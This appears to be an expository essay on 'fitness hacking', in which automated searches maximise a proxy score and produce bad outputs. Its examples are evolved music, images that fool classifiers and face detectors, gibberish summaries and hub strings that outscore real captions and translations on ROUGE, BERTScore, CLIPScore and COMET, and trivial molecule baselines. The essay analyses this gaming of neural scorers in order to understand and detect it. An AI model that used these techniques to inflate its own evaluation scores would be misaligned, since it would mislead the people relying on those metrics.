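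A melody search can produce any sequence of notes, but in code-breaking the ciphertext restricts the candidates. The search can choose only among 26! keys, about $4 \times 10^{26}$, and every key gives a decryption with the same pattern of repeated letters as the ciphertext. If the third and ninth letters of the ciphertext differ, they differ in every decryption. No key can turn an ordinary message into a string of Es or an endless repetition of "the", so the strings that would score higher than real English on likelihood are not among the candidates.

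Claude Shannon worked out how much text is enough. Choosing among 26! keys takes $\log_2 26! \approx 88.4$ bits. A letter of English could carry up to 4.7 bits but carries only about 1.5, so each letter of ciphertext supplies roughly 3.2 bits of evidence against wrong keys. The unicity distance is the length at which the evidence matches the number of keys:

$$\frac{88.4}{3.2} \approx 28 \text{ letters}$$

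With only 10 letters of ciphertext, a vast number of keys produce plausible English, so the best-scoring key is probably wrong. With well over 28 letters, only the true key is likely to produce anything that reads as English.

The figure assumes a perfect model of English, but a score based on letter pairs captures less of the language's structure. Shannon estimated 3.56 bits per letter for a letter-pair model, so each letter gives only about 1.1 bits of evidence, and the required length grows to nearly 80 letters. The calculation shows only that the right key should score highest, not that a search will find it.

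Other tasks fall between these extremes. In translation, the source sentence makes some outputs less probable but forbids none, so the empty translation remains available. Herremans and colleagues fixed the pattern of repeated sections and the first and last notes, but their likelihood search still oscillated because those limits allowed loops. A restriction helps if it excludes the degenerate outputs and keeps the good ones, not if it merely reduces the number of candidates.

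### What the theory leaves open

None of these results establishes how often fitness hacking happens. The derivations identify the best-scoring output, but a search may stop well short of it, and the translation experiments show that stopping short can improve the output. Hackability means that a reversed pair exists, but a search may not find one. Karwowski and colleagues did measure a frequency, 19.3 per cent, but it applies to their randomly generated worlds and would change if those worlds were generated differently. Predicting a rate for melodies would require knowing how quality and error are distributed among the candidates that a particular search visits. No formula gives that distribution, so someone has to run the search and have people judge the output.

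## Case reports from evolved music

People have been running such searches since the early 1990s, mostly in music, and have usually judged the output themselves. Their papers resemble medical case reports in that each describes a single system, what it produced and what its makers thought of the result.

### A bebop player and its critics

In 1994, Lee Spector and Adam Alpern published one of the clearest reports. Their system evolved programs for trading fours, a jazz custom in which one musician improvises four measures and another answers with four more. A human plays the first four measures, and the evolved program answers.

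In Spector and Alpern's *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure*, the programs are built from 13 functions, many of them textbook devices such as playing a melody backwards, turning it upside down or stretching its notes. The call is a program's only input, but some functions can also draw on a case base, a library of melodies by the saxophonist Charlie Parker. The search kept a population of 250 programs for up to 21 generations and tried each program on five calls, so it may have scored about 26,000 responses.

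The fitness function combined five criteria from a 1988 jazz text by Baker: tonal novelty balance, rhythmic novelty balance, tonal response balance, skip balance and rhythmic coherence. Loughran and O'Neill explain in their review that the criteria compared each response with the melodies in the case base, so the score was rule-based but also depended on a corpus. The word "balance" in four of the names suggests that those criteria penalised both too much and too little of a feature. Spector and Alpern had therefore guarded against the crudest tricks, such as a response made entirely of large leaps.

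The best program in the random first generation applied two functions to the call. The best program of the whole run applied 18, including two reversals in a row, which cancel out. But Spector and Alpern noted that the highest-scoring melodies were not the ones they liked best.

This disagreement is a real example of the reversed pair in Skalse and colleagues' definition. It doesn't show that evolution made the music worse, because the high-scoring responses could have been much better than those of the first generation, and Spector and Alpern could have liked them second best.

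Loughran and O'Neill also did not regard it as a refutation. In their view, a system that makes art should be able to satisfy whichever criteria a user supplies, within a given range, without anyone first settling which criteria are right. On that view, the search had worked, and any fault lay with the criteria. One of their slides is headed "In the Critic Lies the Power". This is a fair way to evaluate a search method, but the user still has to find criteria worth satisfying.

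In 1995 they tried to learn the criteria from Parker instead, using a neural network with 192 inputs, a middle layer of 96 units and 2 outputs. They wanted the network to recognise a reasonable continuation of a jazz fragment. Spector explains on the project's web page, *GenBebop*, that they trained it on a small set of Parker melodies and that calls and responses were now one measure long.

The slides show how a program evolved with this network as the critic responded to a call from Parker's "Billie's Bounce". Its response has several times as many notes as Parker's own first measure. This would make sense if the network's training data had no measures that crowded and it gave the response a high score by accident, though a single example can't establish this. Spector and Alpern then combined the network with rules in a hybrid critic. The program evolved with that critic answered the same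 call with about as few notes as Parker, and Loughran and O'Neill report that the hybrid gave the best results.

William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, says in a note on Spector and Alpern's 1995 paper that the high-fitness music again did not appeal artistically to the author.

The two years are hard to compare because much more than the critic changed. The 1995 programs used general-purpose functions for looping, comparing numbers and copying notes, the responses were shorter, and the search used a different selection method. The neural and hybrid critics are easier to compare, since the programs evolved under each were built from the same set of functions. Some of those functions copy notes from the case base, and the program evolved under the hybrid critic calls the one that copies stored responses more than a dozen times. When a critic rewards continuations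 like Parker's, copying Parker's own is an obvious way to score well. The slides do not report how much of each response came from Parker.

### Networks trained on listeners

In *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) trained a neural network to replace GenJam's human mentors, using ratings the mentors had already given to many of its melodic ideas. They used cascade correlation, which builds a network by adding units one at a time. The abstract mentions "a discussion of why this approach failed". According to Loughran and O'Neill, Biles concluded that people listen in complex and subtle ways that statistical models such as neural networks do not capture well.

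This may not have been fitness hacking. Biles's explanation suggests that the network predicted ratings badly even for ordinary measures, before any search began. In fitness hacking, the network would predict ratings well for ordinary measures and fail only on the odd ones that a search finds.

GenJam's ratings were also hard to learn from. In *Life with GenJam*, Biles reports that mentors used the two keys for "good" and "bad" very differently. Some tapped on every beat, some tapped rapidly all the time, and some made one deliberate tap every several measures. Two mentors with the same taste could therefore give the same measure very different totals. This does little harm in an interactive search, which only needs the better measure to have the higher total by any margin, but a network trained to predict the totals would have to learn the tapping habits along with the taste. Timing adds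 more noise, because the program credits each tap to whatever was playing two beats earlier, and mentors react at different speeds.

The GP-Music system of Johanson and Poli, from the late 1990s, had an easier task, evolving short single-voice melodies whose notes all had the same length. A user rated 20 melodies in each of 10 generations, and these ratings trained a network that could then replace the user in longer searches. In three trials with the network, the system evolved pleasant and interesting music, but less consistently than when a person did the rating. Biles judged it more harshly in the 2004 tutorial, writing that a version trained on ratings from 1 to 100 "worked less badly" and that even toy domains are tricky.

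Twenty years after Biles's first attempt, a student project tried recurrent networks, which read a melody in order. *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) describes a search based on GenJam that evolved solos for one instrument, and compares human feedback with the networks' scores in sessions with human participants. The networks could effectively fill the human's role but still had many weaknesses. The early failure therefore shows only that one network, trained on one kind of rating, was not good enough, not that networks cannot learn to rate melodies.

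### Singers and critics that evolve together

Any fixed critic gives the search a fixed target, which it can eventually exploit. In 1999 Peter Todd and Gregory Werner let the critics evolve too. They modelled their system on birdsong, with a population of simulated males that sing and females that listen.

In the version that Loughran and O'Neill describe most fully, a male's genes are a 32-note melody, and a female's genes are a table that rates every possible step from one note to another. Each female hears the males' songs and mates with the one male whose song rates highest, so a male may have several mates or none. Each pair produces one child, and the program then cuts the population back to its original size.

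The female's table has the same form as the Markov models of the last section, but it isn't built from a corpus. If the table never changed, the song with the highest total rating would tend towards a short loop. But the tables do change, so a song that suits one generation of females may not suit the next. Todd and Werner got the diversity and novelty they wanted, but they judged that the final melodies lacked musical structure and were not pleasant.

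That outcome follows from how the system assigns offspring. Every female mates once, so her taste, whether odd or refined, doesn't affect how often she mates. Selection favors males that please the females, but it doesn't push the females' tastes toward those of human listeners. The model avoided the repetitive loop but still produced poor tunes, so a lack of variety was not the only problem with evolved melodies.

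Such models also had purposes other than producing pleasant tunes. An abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography describes a similar society of male composers and female critics as a way to study how mate choice might shape musical taste. For that purpose, a changing song can be a good result even if it is unpleasant.

### Matching the statistics of a corpus

In many kinds of music, pitches, durations, melodic intervals and pairs of intervals often follow Zipf's law to some degree. Bill Manaris and colleagues based their fitness target on this pattern, a reasonable choice because earlier research had linked such distributions to pleasantness. Their first system scored evolving pieces by how closely they fit Zipf's law. A later system, NEvMuse, scored them with a neural network trained on the Zipf measurements.

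Loughran and O'Neill, who used Zipf distributions in their own melody system, do not report how listeners judged the music that Manaris and colleagues evolved. A single Zipf measure can miss large differences between melodies. For example, a melody with 12 Cs, 6 Gs, 4 As and 3 Es fits Zipf's law exactly, because the counts are 12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4. It still fits if the notes are put in any other order or if F sharp replaces every G, although a pitch histogram would show the F sharps.

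Measuring several features at once helps. If the 25 notes are sorted, with all the Cs first, 21 of the 24 intervals are repeated notes and the other three occur once each. That is far from a Zipf distribution, so the sorted version would score poorly on a measure of intervals. Many other shuffles would still score well on both measures.

Alfonseca and colleagues scored pieces by their compression distance to a few guide pieces. Sulyok describes the aim as evolving pieces reminiscent of a certain author and mentions no listening test.

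A search that minimises compression distance to a guide piece is likely to produce a collage of the guide's passages, rather than the loops that likelihood favours. Suppose the guide compresses to 120 bytes and a melody of one repeated note compresses to 10. If the two files share nothing, they compress to 130 bytes together, and the distance is (130 − 10)/120, or 1, the same as for any unrelated piece. A melody made of the guide's passages in jumbled order also compresses to about 120 bytes by itself, but it might add only 20 when compressed with the guide, which gives a distance of 20/120, or about 0.17. Asking listeners whether the output recalls the composer would not expose the problem, because a collage of Mozart would still remind them of Mozart. They would also need to judge whether it makes sense as a piece.

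Sulyok's system is the best documented of the three. In *Evolving the process of a virtual composer*, Sulyok, McPherson and Harte compared candidates with Bach's Inventions and Sinfonias, a set of short keyboard pieces. They evolved the starting memory of a simulated computer, including a program of up to 64 kilobytes. The computer runs the program, and each group of four output bytes becomes a note, with one byte each for the track, the time since the previous note, the duration and the pitch.

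Selection pressure was fairly weak. A candidate's chance of surviving to the next generation was 15 per cent of its grade, so a grade of 50 per cent gave it a 7.5 per cent chance. An age limit kept any candidate from staying for long. The program chose the first parent by roulette-wheel selection, then favoured partners that did well on the tests where the first parent was weak. This was meant to keep the population from settling too early on a mediocre type.

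Sulyok and colleagues judge their results mostly favourably. The pieces converged towards the statistics of the corpus and contained recurring patterns and variations, although no fitness test specifically targeted these. The music lacked harmony, and Sulyok and colleagues suggest adding tests that draw more directly on music theory.

The missing harmony is unsurprising because a histogram of pitches does not record which notes sound together. Two tracks can each have a Bach-like mix of notes and still clash throughout. The score did not penalize these clashes, so this is a mild form of fitness hacking.

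The repetition is harder to explain. Sulyok and colleagues say that it emerged solely from the statistical similarities, but there are at least two other possible explanations. First, the encoding may produce it. They note that a single branching instruction can make a program repeat a note, a section or an entire piece, and they had to cap the running time because some programs would loop forever. A program stuck in a loop that contains an output instruction will often write the same notes repeatedly, whatever its grade. Second, a test may have rewarded repetition indirectly. Sulyok's 2015 report lists spectra among the statistics, and a spectrum shows patterns that recur at regular intervals. Measuring the repetition in the random first generation would be a simple way to find out how much the encoding contributes.

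Repetition counts as a success here but as a failure in the bagana study, where the melodies oscillated between two notes. Both judgements may well be right, since Bach often repeats himself and varies what he repeats. Repetitive output is therefore not by itself evidence that anything went wrong.

### Repetition with no score to blame

Alan de Freitas and Frederico Guimarães ran an evolutionary search with random fitness, so selection did not favor any kind of music. Each individual was one measure, and the whole population, played in order, was the melody. The search started from a known tune. Over time, copies of some measures replaced others by chance, until all or most of the individuals were identical and the melody was a single measure repeated over and over. De Freitas and Guimarães call this takeover.

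Biologists call this process genetic drift, and a simple model shows how fast it works. Suppose a melody has *N* measures, and each place in the next version receives a copy of a randomly chosen measure from the current one, without mutation. Two places copy the same measure with probability 1/*N*. The probability that two places still descend from different original measures after *t* generations is therefore

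$$H_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^t$$

For a 32-measure melody, this falls to one half after 22 generations. After about 60 generations on average, every place holds a copy of the same original measure.

Selection by any score speeds this up. If copies of the best measure double each generation, one measure fills all 32 places after five generations. Even a score that tracked quality perfectly would then produce a melody that repeats one excellent measure.

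Biles met the same problem in GenJam, which builds its solos from a population of 64 measures and a population of 48 phrases. Biles explains that if these converge on variations of a single theme, the solos will repeat that theme over and over. To prevent this, Biles added mutation operators that maintain diversity. A person judged GenJam's music, so an automatic score cannot have caused the problem.

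This control applies only to systems in which the whole population forms a single melody. In Alfonseca and colleagues' system, each candidate is a complete melody, so drift would produce 64 copies of the same melody, and that melody could be as varied as any other. Takeover also could not explain a loop inside one of Sulyok's pieces. Anyone who blames a score for repetition should first run the same encoding and operators with random scores.

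De Freitas and Guimarães made use of this effect. They reasoned that the most interesting melody lies between the familiar tune at the start and the monotonous one at the end, so they developed a measure of the trade-off between originality and diversity to choose a generation in between. They concluded that the system could generate new melodies or develop known ones. The trade-off measure is itself a proxy, but they used it only to decide when to stop, not to guide the search.

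Random fitness has also produced music that people chose to perform. GenDash, by the composer Rodney Waschka, selects at random and plays every individual it creates. Waschka used it to compose an aria, *Sappho's Breath*, first performed in 2001. In *Generative Music Evaluation*, Loughran and O'Neill say this may not be a proper use of evolutionary computation but can make good music if the starting material is good and the operators stay within safe limits.

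GenJam moved in the same direction. *GenJam in Transition* (Biles, 2002) reports that it no longer needs any explicit fitness and relies on crossover and mutation operators with musical knowledge built in. When it trades four-bar phrases with a human player, it varies the player's phrase and immediately plays the result. Biles, who had been to more than 700 jam sessions, found this at least as stimulating as playing with any human at those sessions.

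GenJam must sound competent largely because of its encoding. It picks notes from scales that suit the current chord, so it cannot play a theoretically wrong pitch. If a program can sound competent without a fitness score, then competent output from a program that has one is weak evidence that the score is good.

### What the authors' ears can establish

Many of the reports in Loughran and O'Neill's review are favourable. Eigenfeldt and Pasquier judged that their system produced complete, musically interesting compositions that represented the composer's style. Donnelly and Sheppard scored four-part pieces by rules of melody, harmony and rhythm, and found several desirable musical qualities in the results. Ting and colleagues evolved new melodies from the characteristics of a given phrase, and proposed that their method could imitate a sample without merely copying its notes. These cases show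 that searching against rules or existing music doesn't always produce nonsense. But Loughran and O'Neill put "successfully" in quotation marks when they summarise the field, and add that composition isn't a challenge that can be won.

If the designers of a score listen to the highest-scoring melodies and prefer others, their report shows that high scores and poor quality can occur together in a working system. One honest report is enough to show this, and Spector and Alpern's is especially credible because they had every reason to want the opposite result.

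Neither kind of report shows how common failure is. Suppose half of all systems fail, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in four. Then only one published report in five would describe a failure. Nobody knows the real proportions, and some systems were published without any evidence of their quality. De la Puente and colleagues, the first to compose with grammatical evolution, which uses a grammar to build each candidate, neither presented nor discussed their melodies, according to Loughran and O'Neill. The review covers work only up to 2018, so it cannot show whether later systems do better.

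Authors usually select the examples they present, which in effect adds another round of selection with a human critic. The bebop project's web page has a medley of "illustrative" calls and responses, which is reasonable for introducing the system but doesn't give a good estimate of its average quality. If an author listens to 100 outputs and presents the best, and quality is normally distributed, that example is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the system's typical output.

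The listeners are often the authors, or people taking part in a demonstration. Biles set up GenJam in a booth at an annual technology exposition and let passers-by train new soloists. These mentors tended to report that successive generations got better, whichever way they tapped the keys. Biles calls the findings "interesting, if not terribly rigorous". The mentors had trained the soloists themselves and knew that each generation was meant to be better than the last. They might also have grown used to the style. Playing early and late generations in random order to someone who had not trained the program would address both problems.

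Loughran and O'Neill argued in 2016 that evolutionary musicians need to separate fitness, which drives the search from one generation to the next, from evaluation, which measures how well the whole system composes. They complained that many generative music systems skip evaluation entirely. They preferred autonomous statistical evaluation to human judgement, arguing that computers need not be limited to human ideas of creativity. That might suit research on machine creativity, but it would not help a designer find out whether a score has been hacked, because a statistical evaluation is another proxy and may overlook the same faults.

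A report on a single configuration cannot show whether a failure came from the score, the encoding or the search. Elevated Pitch is one of the few systems in the review that was tested in several configurations. Reddin and colleagues used it to evolve short melodies under four configurations with different fitness functions and grammars. Users preferred the melodies from a structured grammar. A grammar determines which melodies the search can build, so at least some of the quality came from the encoding. Running the same grammar with random scores would show how much the fitness function added.

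## Experiments that set out to find bad outputs with high scores

Whether an evolved melody is dull is partly a matter of taste. Some researchers avoid arguments about taste by finding or building an output that nobody would defend. They then score it with a measure that people already rely on and compare the result with the scores of good work.

A single bad output with a high score proves that the score can be hacked, but not that a designer's own search would produce such an output. If a researcher built the output by hand, no search has found it. If a search found it but could choose only among worthless candidates, good candidates might have scored even higher. The result is most relevant to ordinary practice when researchers ran a normal search for good outputs and still got bad ones.

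### Pictures evolved for a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures for two neural networks that classify images. They had hoped that the pictures would be recognisable. One network reads handwritten digits and mislabels only 0.94 per cent of test images. The other sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as starfish and baseball, and learned from 1.3 million pictures in the ImageNet collection.

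A picture's fitness for a class was the network's confidence in that class. The network computes a number $z_k$ for each class *k* and converts these numbers into confidences:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The confidences always add up to 1, so they only compare the classes with one another and leave no share for "none of these". If a picture's raw score for the digit 3 is 11.4 higher than its score for each of the other nine digits, the confidence for 3 is 99.99 per cent, whether or not the picture looks like a 3.

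The search kept the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. At each step it mutated one of these pictures, and the new picture replaced the stored one in every class where it scored higher. Nguyen and colleagues say that evolving pictures for one class at a time made no difference to the results.

The experiments used two image encodings. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately and starts from random static, so a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels takes 196,608 numbers. The indirect encoding is a small network that receives a pixel's position and returns its colour. Because the same network colours every pixel, it easily produces symmetry and repetition. For example, passing the horizontal position through a bell-shaped curve makes the left half mirror the right.

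| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images evolved to be classified as digits looked nothing like handwriting. For photograph classes, evolving static mostly failed, although it reached at least 99 per cent confidence in 45 classes. The indirect encoding did far better with a quarter as many generations, and its median confidence was similar to that for real photographs.

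The indirect encoding can produce recognisable pictures. On the website Picbreeder, people evolve images with the same encoding by choosing the ones they like, and they have bred images that both people and the ImageNet network recognise. The score, rather than the encoding, therefore led the search away from such pictures. Few case reports from music include such a clear comparison.

Many of the indirectly encoded pictures contain a few distinctive features of the class but not the object itself. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. A picture can score well with only the features that separate its class from the others. Many pictures also repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the confidence fell a little in many cases, so the repetition was not just a by-product of the encoding,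 and in that respect these pictures resemble the trill.

The label "worthless" may be too strong for some of the pictures. Some look like their class once a viewer knows the answer, and the University of Wyoming Art Museum accepted some for a selective competition and displayed them. They failed as pictures of starfish, which is what the score was meant to measure, but they might have pleased a designer who wanted striking abstract images.

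### Second opinions and retraining

Only about a fifth of the pictures evolved for one ImageNet network got the same label from a network with a different design, so checking the results with that second network after the search would expose most of the false pictures. Adding other networks to the fitness score helps less. When Nguyen and colleagues used the average confidence of three different networks as the fitness, evolution still found pictures with at least 90 per cent confidence in 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2 per cent.

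*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* also describes an attempt to train networks to recognise the evolved pictures. The researchers added an eleventh class to the ten digits, filled it with evolved pictures, trained a new network, and then evolved pictures to fool that network. After 15 rounds, a quarter of the training images were evolved fakes, but evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

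Retraining seemed to work much better on photographs. After one round with 9,000 fakes, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that pictures from the indirect encoding are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

A further test supports that suspicion. The researchers showed the retrained network 70 recognisable Picbreeder images that it had never seen, and it classified 45 of them as fakes. It had learned, at least in part, to detect the encoding. This gives a designer poor protection, because such a network would also give a low score to a good picture made with the same encoding. The fall to 11.7 per cent shows that the old method stopped working, but not that the network had become better at judging pictures.

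Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures to networks that learn only to separate classes and can give confident labels to images far from any training picture. They suggest that a model of how probable an image is might help, since it could be used to discount confident labels on improbable images. It is sensible to use such a model as a filter, but not as the score that the search maximises.

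### Faces that a detector accepts

A face detector gives a similar score for a single class. In *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces* (2012), Machado, Correia and Romero evolved images until a detector classified them as faces. A detector normally outputs only yes or no, which doesn't distinguish near misses from other rejected images, so they built the fitness from its intermediate results.

The same researchers describe the details in *Improving Face Detection* (2014). Their detector is a chain of 14 tests, and it rejects an image at the first test the image fails. If an image *x* passes $n(x)$ tests and exceeds the threshold of test *i* by at most $d_i(x)$, its fitness is

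$$f(x) = 10\,n(x) + \sum_i i\,d_i(x)$$

Each image comes from a mathematical expression in the pixel's coordinates. Each run evolved a population of 100 for 50 generations, trying roughly 5,000 images. Machado and colleagues discarded the 23 per cent of runs that found fewer than 300 images the detector accepted. The other runs succeeded with fewer candidates than the 16,000 melodies of a long musical search, so deceiving this detector did not take unusual selection pressure.

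The program in this experiment counted every image the detector accepted as a false alarm, without a person checking, but some accepted images may be fair likenesses. *Evolving Figurative Images Using Expression-Based Evolutionary Art* (2014) reports that guiding evolution with a detector also produced images evocative of human faces, and that the approach works for other kinds of object too. A high score of this kind therefore doesn't show whether an image is a fair likeness or nonsense.

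Machado and colleagues used the accepted images to improve the detector. They added the images to its examples of non-faces and retrained it, once for each of 30 runs. On two sets of ordinary pictures, false alarms fell by 25 per cent on average, while the number of real faces found fell only slightly, from 852 to 844 out of 902. Nobody had evolved these pictures to deceive the detector, so the results don't conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that evolved images still fooled retrained digit classifiers. A critic can improve on ordinary pictures and still be fooled by a new search. Repeated retraining, including of critics for art, is discussed with the tests of remedies.

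### Summaries that summarise nothing

Researchers usually score summarising programs by how similar their output is to a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. If the two summaries have 50 words each and share 24, the score is 2 × 24/(50 + 50), or 48 per cent, regardless of word order. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. BERTScore uses a neural network to turn each word into a vector, then matches each vector with the most similar one in the other text.

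Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built a system that combines broken fragments of a news article with strings of meaningless symbols. The output is unfit to read, but over 11,490 test articles it scored 48.18 on ROUGE-1, while the best of six real summarisers scored 46.67. It also scored higher than that summariser on ROUGE-L (45.35 to 43.54). It scored lower on ROUGE-2 (19.84 to 22.15), as one would expect from text with broken word order.

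The fragments contain names and events from the article, and a patient reader could recover part of the story. They scored well on word overlap because they used the right words, even though the form was wrong. A shuffled tune can score well on a pitch histogram for the same reason.

A genetic algorithm that could use only characters other than letters and digits found strings with no content that scored 87.80 on BERTScore, ahead of three of the six real summarisers. The best real summariser still scored higher, at 88.85. The experiment shows that evolution can find nonsense that outscores some real summarisers. Because the algorithm had no chance of finding a proper summary, the experiment does not show that nonsense would win in a search that could find both.

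A single full stop did even better, averaging about 89.2 on the same scale when compared with natural sentences. This is higher than all six real summarisers in the comparison, partly because their scores fall in a narrow range, from 86.44 to 88.85, where a small advantage is enough to pass them all.

Mu and Lim point out that a simple check for runs of symbols would catch their output. On a sample of 100 articles, a grammar check based on correcting errors ranked the false summaries last, but one based on sentence structure ranked them above those from two of the real summarisers.

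### One output that resembles everything

The full stop is an extreme case of a hub. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) describes hubness as a phenomenon of high-dimensional spaces, where a few points appear disproportionately often among the nearest neighbours of other points. Hubness matters for any score based on embedding similarity.

Hubs can cause problems even when nobody constructs them deliberately. *GICDM* (2026) found them in every embedding it tested, including one of music recordings from the Free Music Archive. *TowerBridge* (2026) describes a test in which networks searched for the photograph that matched a caption. The hubs were about the 5 per cent of photographs returned most often, and in the median case they made up 28.1 per cent of the wrong answers.

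A short derivation shows what a search can do with this. Suppose a designer scores a candidate vector *v* by its average cosine with *N* corpus vectors $u_i$. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(v,u_i) = \frac{v}{\|v\|}\cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|}$$

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) note in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* that the right-hand side is largest when *v* points in the direction of *m*, the centre of the corpus. The maximum equals the length of *m*. In a large corpus, the square of that length is almost exactly the average cosine between two works. If that average is 0.25, a candidate in the direction of *m* has an average cosine of 0.5 with the corpus, twice that of a typical work.

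Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, report that in one network a caption has an average cosine of 0.219 with other captions. The formula predicts 0.468 for the centre, close to the 0.454 they measured.

When the score compares embeddings, an exact copy of a corpus work gets the maximum of 1 if the designer uses similarity to the closest work. If the designer instead averages similarity over the corpus, the best answer is the centre of the corpus embeddings, a point in the network's vector space that may not be near any actual picture, text or tune.

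Zhang and colleagues altered ordinary pictures so slightly that people would still see the original, then tested them in networks that place pictures and captions in the same space. One altered picture ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, although they had used only 100 captions to make it. The unaltered picture that ranked first most often did so for only 102. Real pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.311 with their own captions, while an altered one reached 0.392 with captions in general. A picture near the centre of the captions can therefore outrank the correct picture, because the correct one isn't very close to its caption either. In a similar test, altered sound clips ranked first for more than half of the captions.

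Comparing pictures with pictures was safer than comparing them with captions. In the same network, an altered picture ranked first for only 5.5 per cent of query pictures, though it was in the top ten for 87.7 per cent. Pictures lie much closer to each other than to captions, so genuine matches are harder to outrank. That helps a designer who scores an output by its closest work in the corpus, but not one who averages over the whole corpus, because then no close match to a single work can outscore an output at the centre.

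Zhang and colleagues also tested a known correction, which lowers the similarity of items that come up for many unrelated queries. It cut the all-purpose hubs' share of first places from 85.1 per cent to zero, but hubs aimed at one theme still came first for 95.3 per cent of captions on that theme. A corpus in a single style is probably more like one theme than a varied set of queries, so the correction may do little for it.

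### Strings that beat human captions and real translations

Text is harder to adjust than a picture because letters can't be changed by tiny amounts. Deguchi and colleagues still found hub texts for CLIPScore, which rates a caption by 2.5 times its cosine similarity with the picture. One meaningless string, which began "today color photo" and continued with fragments of words and punctuation, averaged 0.842 on a standard set of everyday photographs. Human-written captions for the same photographs averaged 0.759, and the string scored higher than the human caption on 78.6 per cent of them.

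They repeated this with ten networks, finding a separate string for each. On photographs like those used to find it, the string scored higher on average than human captions in all ten networks. On a collection with less familiar objects, it did so in five. The network that did worst on the familiar photographs was one whose scores are known to agree well with human judgement. Its string beat human captions 90 per cent of the time on those photographs and 41.1 per cent of the time on the unfamiliar collection. Agreeing with people about ordinary captions evidently does little to stop a network from giving a high score to a string that no person would write.

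A network had to pick the caption that best matched a photograph from a set of captions. Adding a randomly chosen caption to the set, as a control, left the network's accuracy at 50.5 per cent. Adding the hub string instead lowered it to 44.2 per cent, so the drop came from that particular string and not from having one more wrong answer.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) submitted the same gibberish string as the Japanese translation of every English test sentence. The string scored 79.1 on COMET, a neural score for translations, while a real translation model's output scored 71.4. On chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, the string scored only 2.7 and the real translations 21.4, so this simpler score was enough to detect the string.

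The best vector, which did not have to correspond to any text, scored 91.1. A fluent Japanese sentence derived from that vector scored 61.3, which is far too high for a sentence unrelated to the English but still well below the real translations. The score reached 79.1 only when the search could mix any symbols from several languages.

Bad outputs with high scores could have practical consequences, because organisers of a 2024 translation competition used COMET to help decide which systems people would evaluate. On the previous year's English–Japanese leaderboard, Deguchi and colleagues' string would have finished above six real systems, though it had an advantage because they had tuned it on the same sentences.

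The search that found the COMET string tried about 35 million candidates, more than 2,000 times as many as the 16,000 melodies of a long run, and started from a text already aimed at the best vector. An evolutionary search that starts with random tunes and stops after a thousand generations may never come near a hub like this. These experiments show that hubs exist and that a large search with a good starting point can find them, but they provide little evidence of how often a smaller search from random tunes would.

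There are hints that milder versions occur without anybody looking for them. According to *L-CLIPScore* (2025), a captioning model trained directly on a CLIP-based score came to favour visual patterns and neglect the language of its captions. Adding a second score that compares captions with human ones solved the problem. In *SPECS* (2025), researchers trained a caption score to reward precise detail, but as a side effect some captions became overly similar to many pictures, which made hubs more of a problem.

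### Molecules with one extra carbon

Even a plausible output can show that a score measures the wrong thing. Chemists use generative models to propose new molecules, and a typical benchmark tests whether these are chemically valid, different from each other, absent from the training set and statistically similar to it.

In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) used a baseline called AddCarbon, which inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule. Heidenreich's summary, *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, reports that this trivial model achieves near-perfect scores on widely used benchmarks of resemblance.

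In music, a program could copy a 100-note melody from the corpus and add one note somewhere in the middle. The result isn't an exact copy, so it passes a simple test of novelty. Its edit distance from the original is 1, and no pitch's share of the notes changes by as much as one percentage point. If the original was good, the new melody is probably nearly as good, but the program composed only one of its notes.

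AddCarbon, which did not come from a search, gets a near-perfect score without learning anything. People are wrong to take such a score as evidence that a model has learned to invent molecules of a certain kind. AddCarbon's molecules aren't worthless, though, because a single added carbon can change how a drug behaves, and a chemist might want to test some of them.

Renz and colleagues also studied optimisation with trained models supplying the score. Molecules that scored highly on the model guiding the search scored poorly on control models trained on similar data for the same target. *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation (2021)* attributes this to problems with the predictive models, not the search methods. That may well be right, and it shows what to repair. But it hardly rules out fitness hacking, because the predictive model is the fitness function, and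 its problems are the weakness that the search exploited.

### Noise, templates and near-copies

The bad outputs in these experiments fall into three rough types, and the checks that catch one type often miss another.

| Type | Examples | Why it scores well | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Static labelled as digits, hub strings, symbol strings | The network's score is unreliable on unfamiliar input | A glance, or a test of fluency |
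| Template | "Starfish" made of blue and orange, rows of repeated parts | It has the features that the score rewards, without the whole | A viewer who hasn't seen the label |
| Near-copy | AddCarbon molecules | It inherits the statistics of a real work | Distance to the nearest known work |

Noise makes the most striking demonstrations, but it is the easiest type of bad output to deal with, because a person would reject it immediately and an automatic fluency test often will too. Deguchi and colleagues warn that such a test may also reject unusual but legitimate text, such as passages full of technical terms.

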